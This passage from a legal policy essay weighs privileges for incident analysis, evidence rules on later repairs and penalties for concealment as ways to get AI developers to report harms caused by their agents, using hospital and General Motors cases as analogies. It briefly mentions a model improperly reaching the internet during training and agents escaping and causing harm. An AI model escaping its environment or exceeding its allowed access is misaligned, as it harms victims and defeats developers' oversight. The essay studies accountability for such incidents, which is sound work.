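American hospitals have stronger protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved patient safety organisation. With narrow exceptions, nobody can then obtain the analysis for a lawsuit or use it as evidence. This protection doesn't cover the patient's medical records or other records that the hospital keeps separately.

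An injured patient can therefore find out what the nurse did, but may not see the hospital's analysis of why the care went wrong. A similar law for AI might let the victim see logs, alerts and messages from the time of the incident while protecting the later analysis of its cause. The victim would have to hire experts to repeat that analysis, which is a heavy burden when only the developer understands its systems. Lacking the developer's analysis would matter much less under strict liability, because the victim needs to prove what the agent did but not why the developer failed to stop it.

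Such a privilege gives developers a reason to label ordinary records as protected analysis. In a similar dispute, *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's highest court held that the federal privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. An AI statute should likewise exclude from the privilege any record that the developer must create under another rule.

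It isn't clear how much a privilege would increase reporting. In 2012, federal inspectors found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the harmful events in a sample of Medicare patients to their own hospital's system. Staff often didn't consider the other events reportable. The patients were in hospital in 2008, before the new privilege was widely available, so the study doesn't test its effect. But the findings suggest that a clear definition of an incident may matter as much as legal protection.

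Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim also cannot use a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model reaches the internet improperly. In an American federal court, a victim couldn't use this change to prove that the earlier monitoring was negligent.

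The victim loses a persuasive piece of evidence, but could still use the change to rebut an argument by OpenAI that better monitoring had been impossible. Many courts also treat an investigation into an accident as separate from the repair, so Rule 407 may not protect the report that led to the change. California's similar rule does not apply to strict product liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's highest court reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unimproved, and risk many more claims, just to keep a repair out of evidence.

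I would readily extend the protection for repairs to AI, since it does victims little harm and removes a reason to delay a fix. A privilege for analysis is harder to justify under negligence, where it could hide the only good evidence of fault. If legislators adopt one, it should apply only when the victim has been notified promptly.

### Making concealment expensive

The opposite approach is to penalize companies that fail to report. American carmakers must tell the federal regulator about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Some General Motors employees knew about faulty ignition switches that could cut the engine and disable the airbags for years before the company began its recall in 2014. The company paid a $35 million civil penalty, the maximum at the time, and later $900 million to settle a criminal case.

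A lawsuit by the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a 2010 crash in Georgia, helped expose the defect. Their expert found that General Motors had changed the switch without changing its part number. A privilege that kept such engineering records out of court would have protected the concealment. The case also shows that a legal duty to report is not enough by itself, since General Motors already had one.

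Increasing damages for concealment takes nothing from victims, but the increase has to be very large if they rarely discover the concealment. In the strict liability example, the developer has a 10% chance of being caught, so silence reduces its expected damages from $10 million to $1 million. Doubling the award for concealment would raise the expected cost of silence to only $2 million, and a fine at California's maximum of $1 million would add $100,000. To make silence as expensive as reporting, a developer caught concealing a $10 million harm would have to pay $100 million in damages and penalties combined.

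Europe's maximum fine could do this for a large company. For a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue, 3% of turnover is $900 million, so a 10% chance of paying it is an expected cost of $90 million. But the fine deters only if the reporting duty covers the incident, and Europe's duty is least certain to cover escapes that cause no physical damage.

Raising the chance of discovery is an alternative to enormous penalties. If letting employees report safely raised that chance from 10% to 50%, a total of $20 million would be enough. In November, a British parliamentary committee listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including weak protection for whistleblowers, the absence of mandatory incident reporting and inadequate routes to redress, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

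If the penalties for missing a reporting deadline are heavy, a developer that finds an old intrusion, or whose managers ignored the first warning, may decide that reporting it late is too risky. The penalty for a late but voluntary report should therefore be much lower than the penalty for concealment that somebody else exposes. The developer would still owe the victim compensation for the original harm and for any extra harm the delay caused, such as further thefts through a flaw that the owner could have fixed.

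A developer also should not be able to avoid a lawsuit by concealing its identity until the time limit for suing has passed. In *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that a defendant who intentionally hides its identity may lose the right to rely on that limit if the victim has made reasonable efforts to find it. A developer that never checked its logs has not intentionally hidden anything. To cover that case, a legislature would need to have the time limit start only when the victim knows, or could reasonably have found out, whose agent caused the harm.
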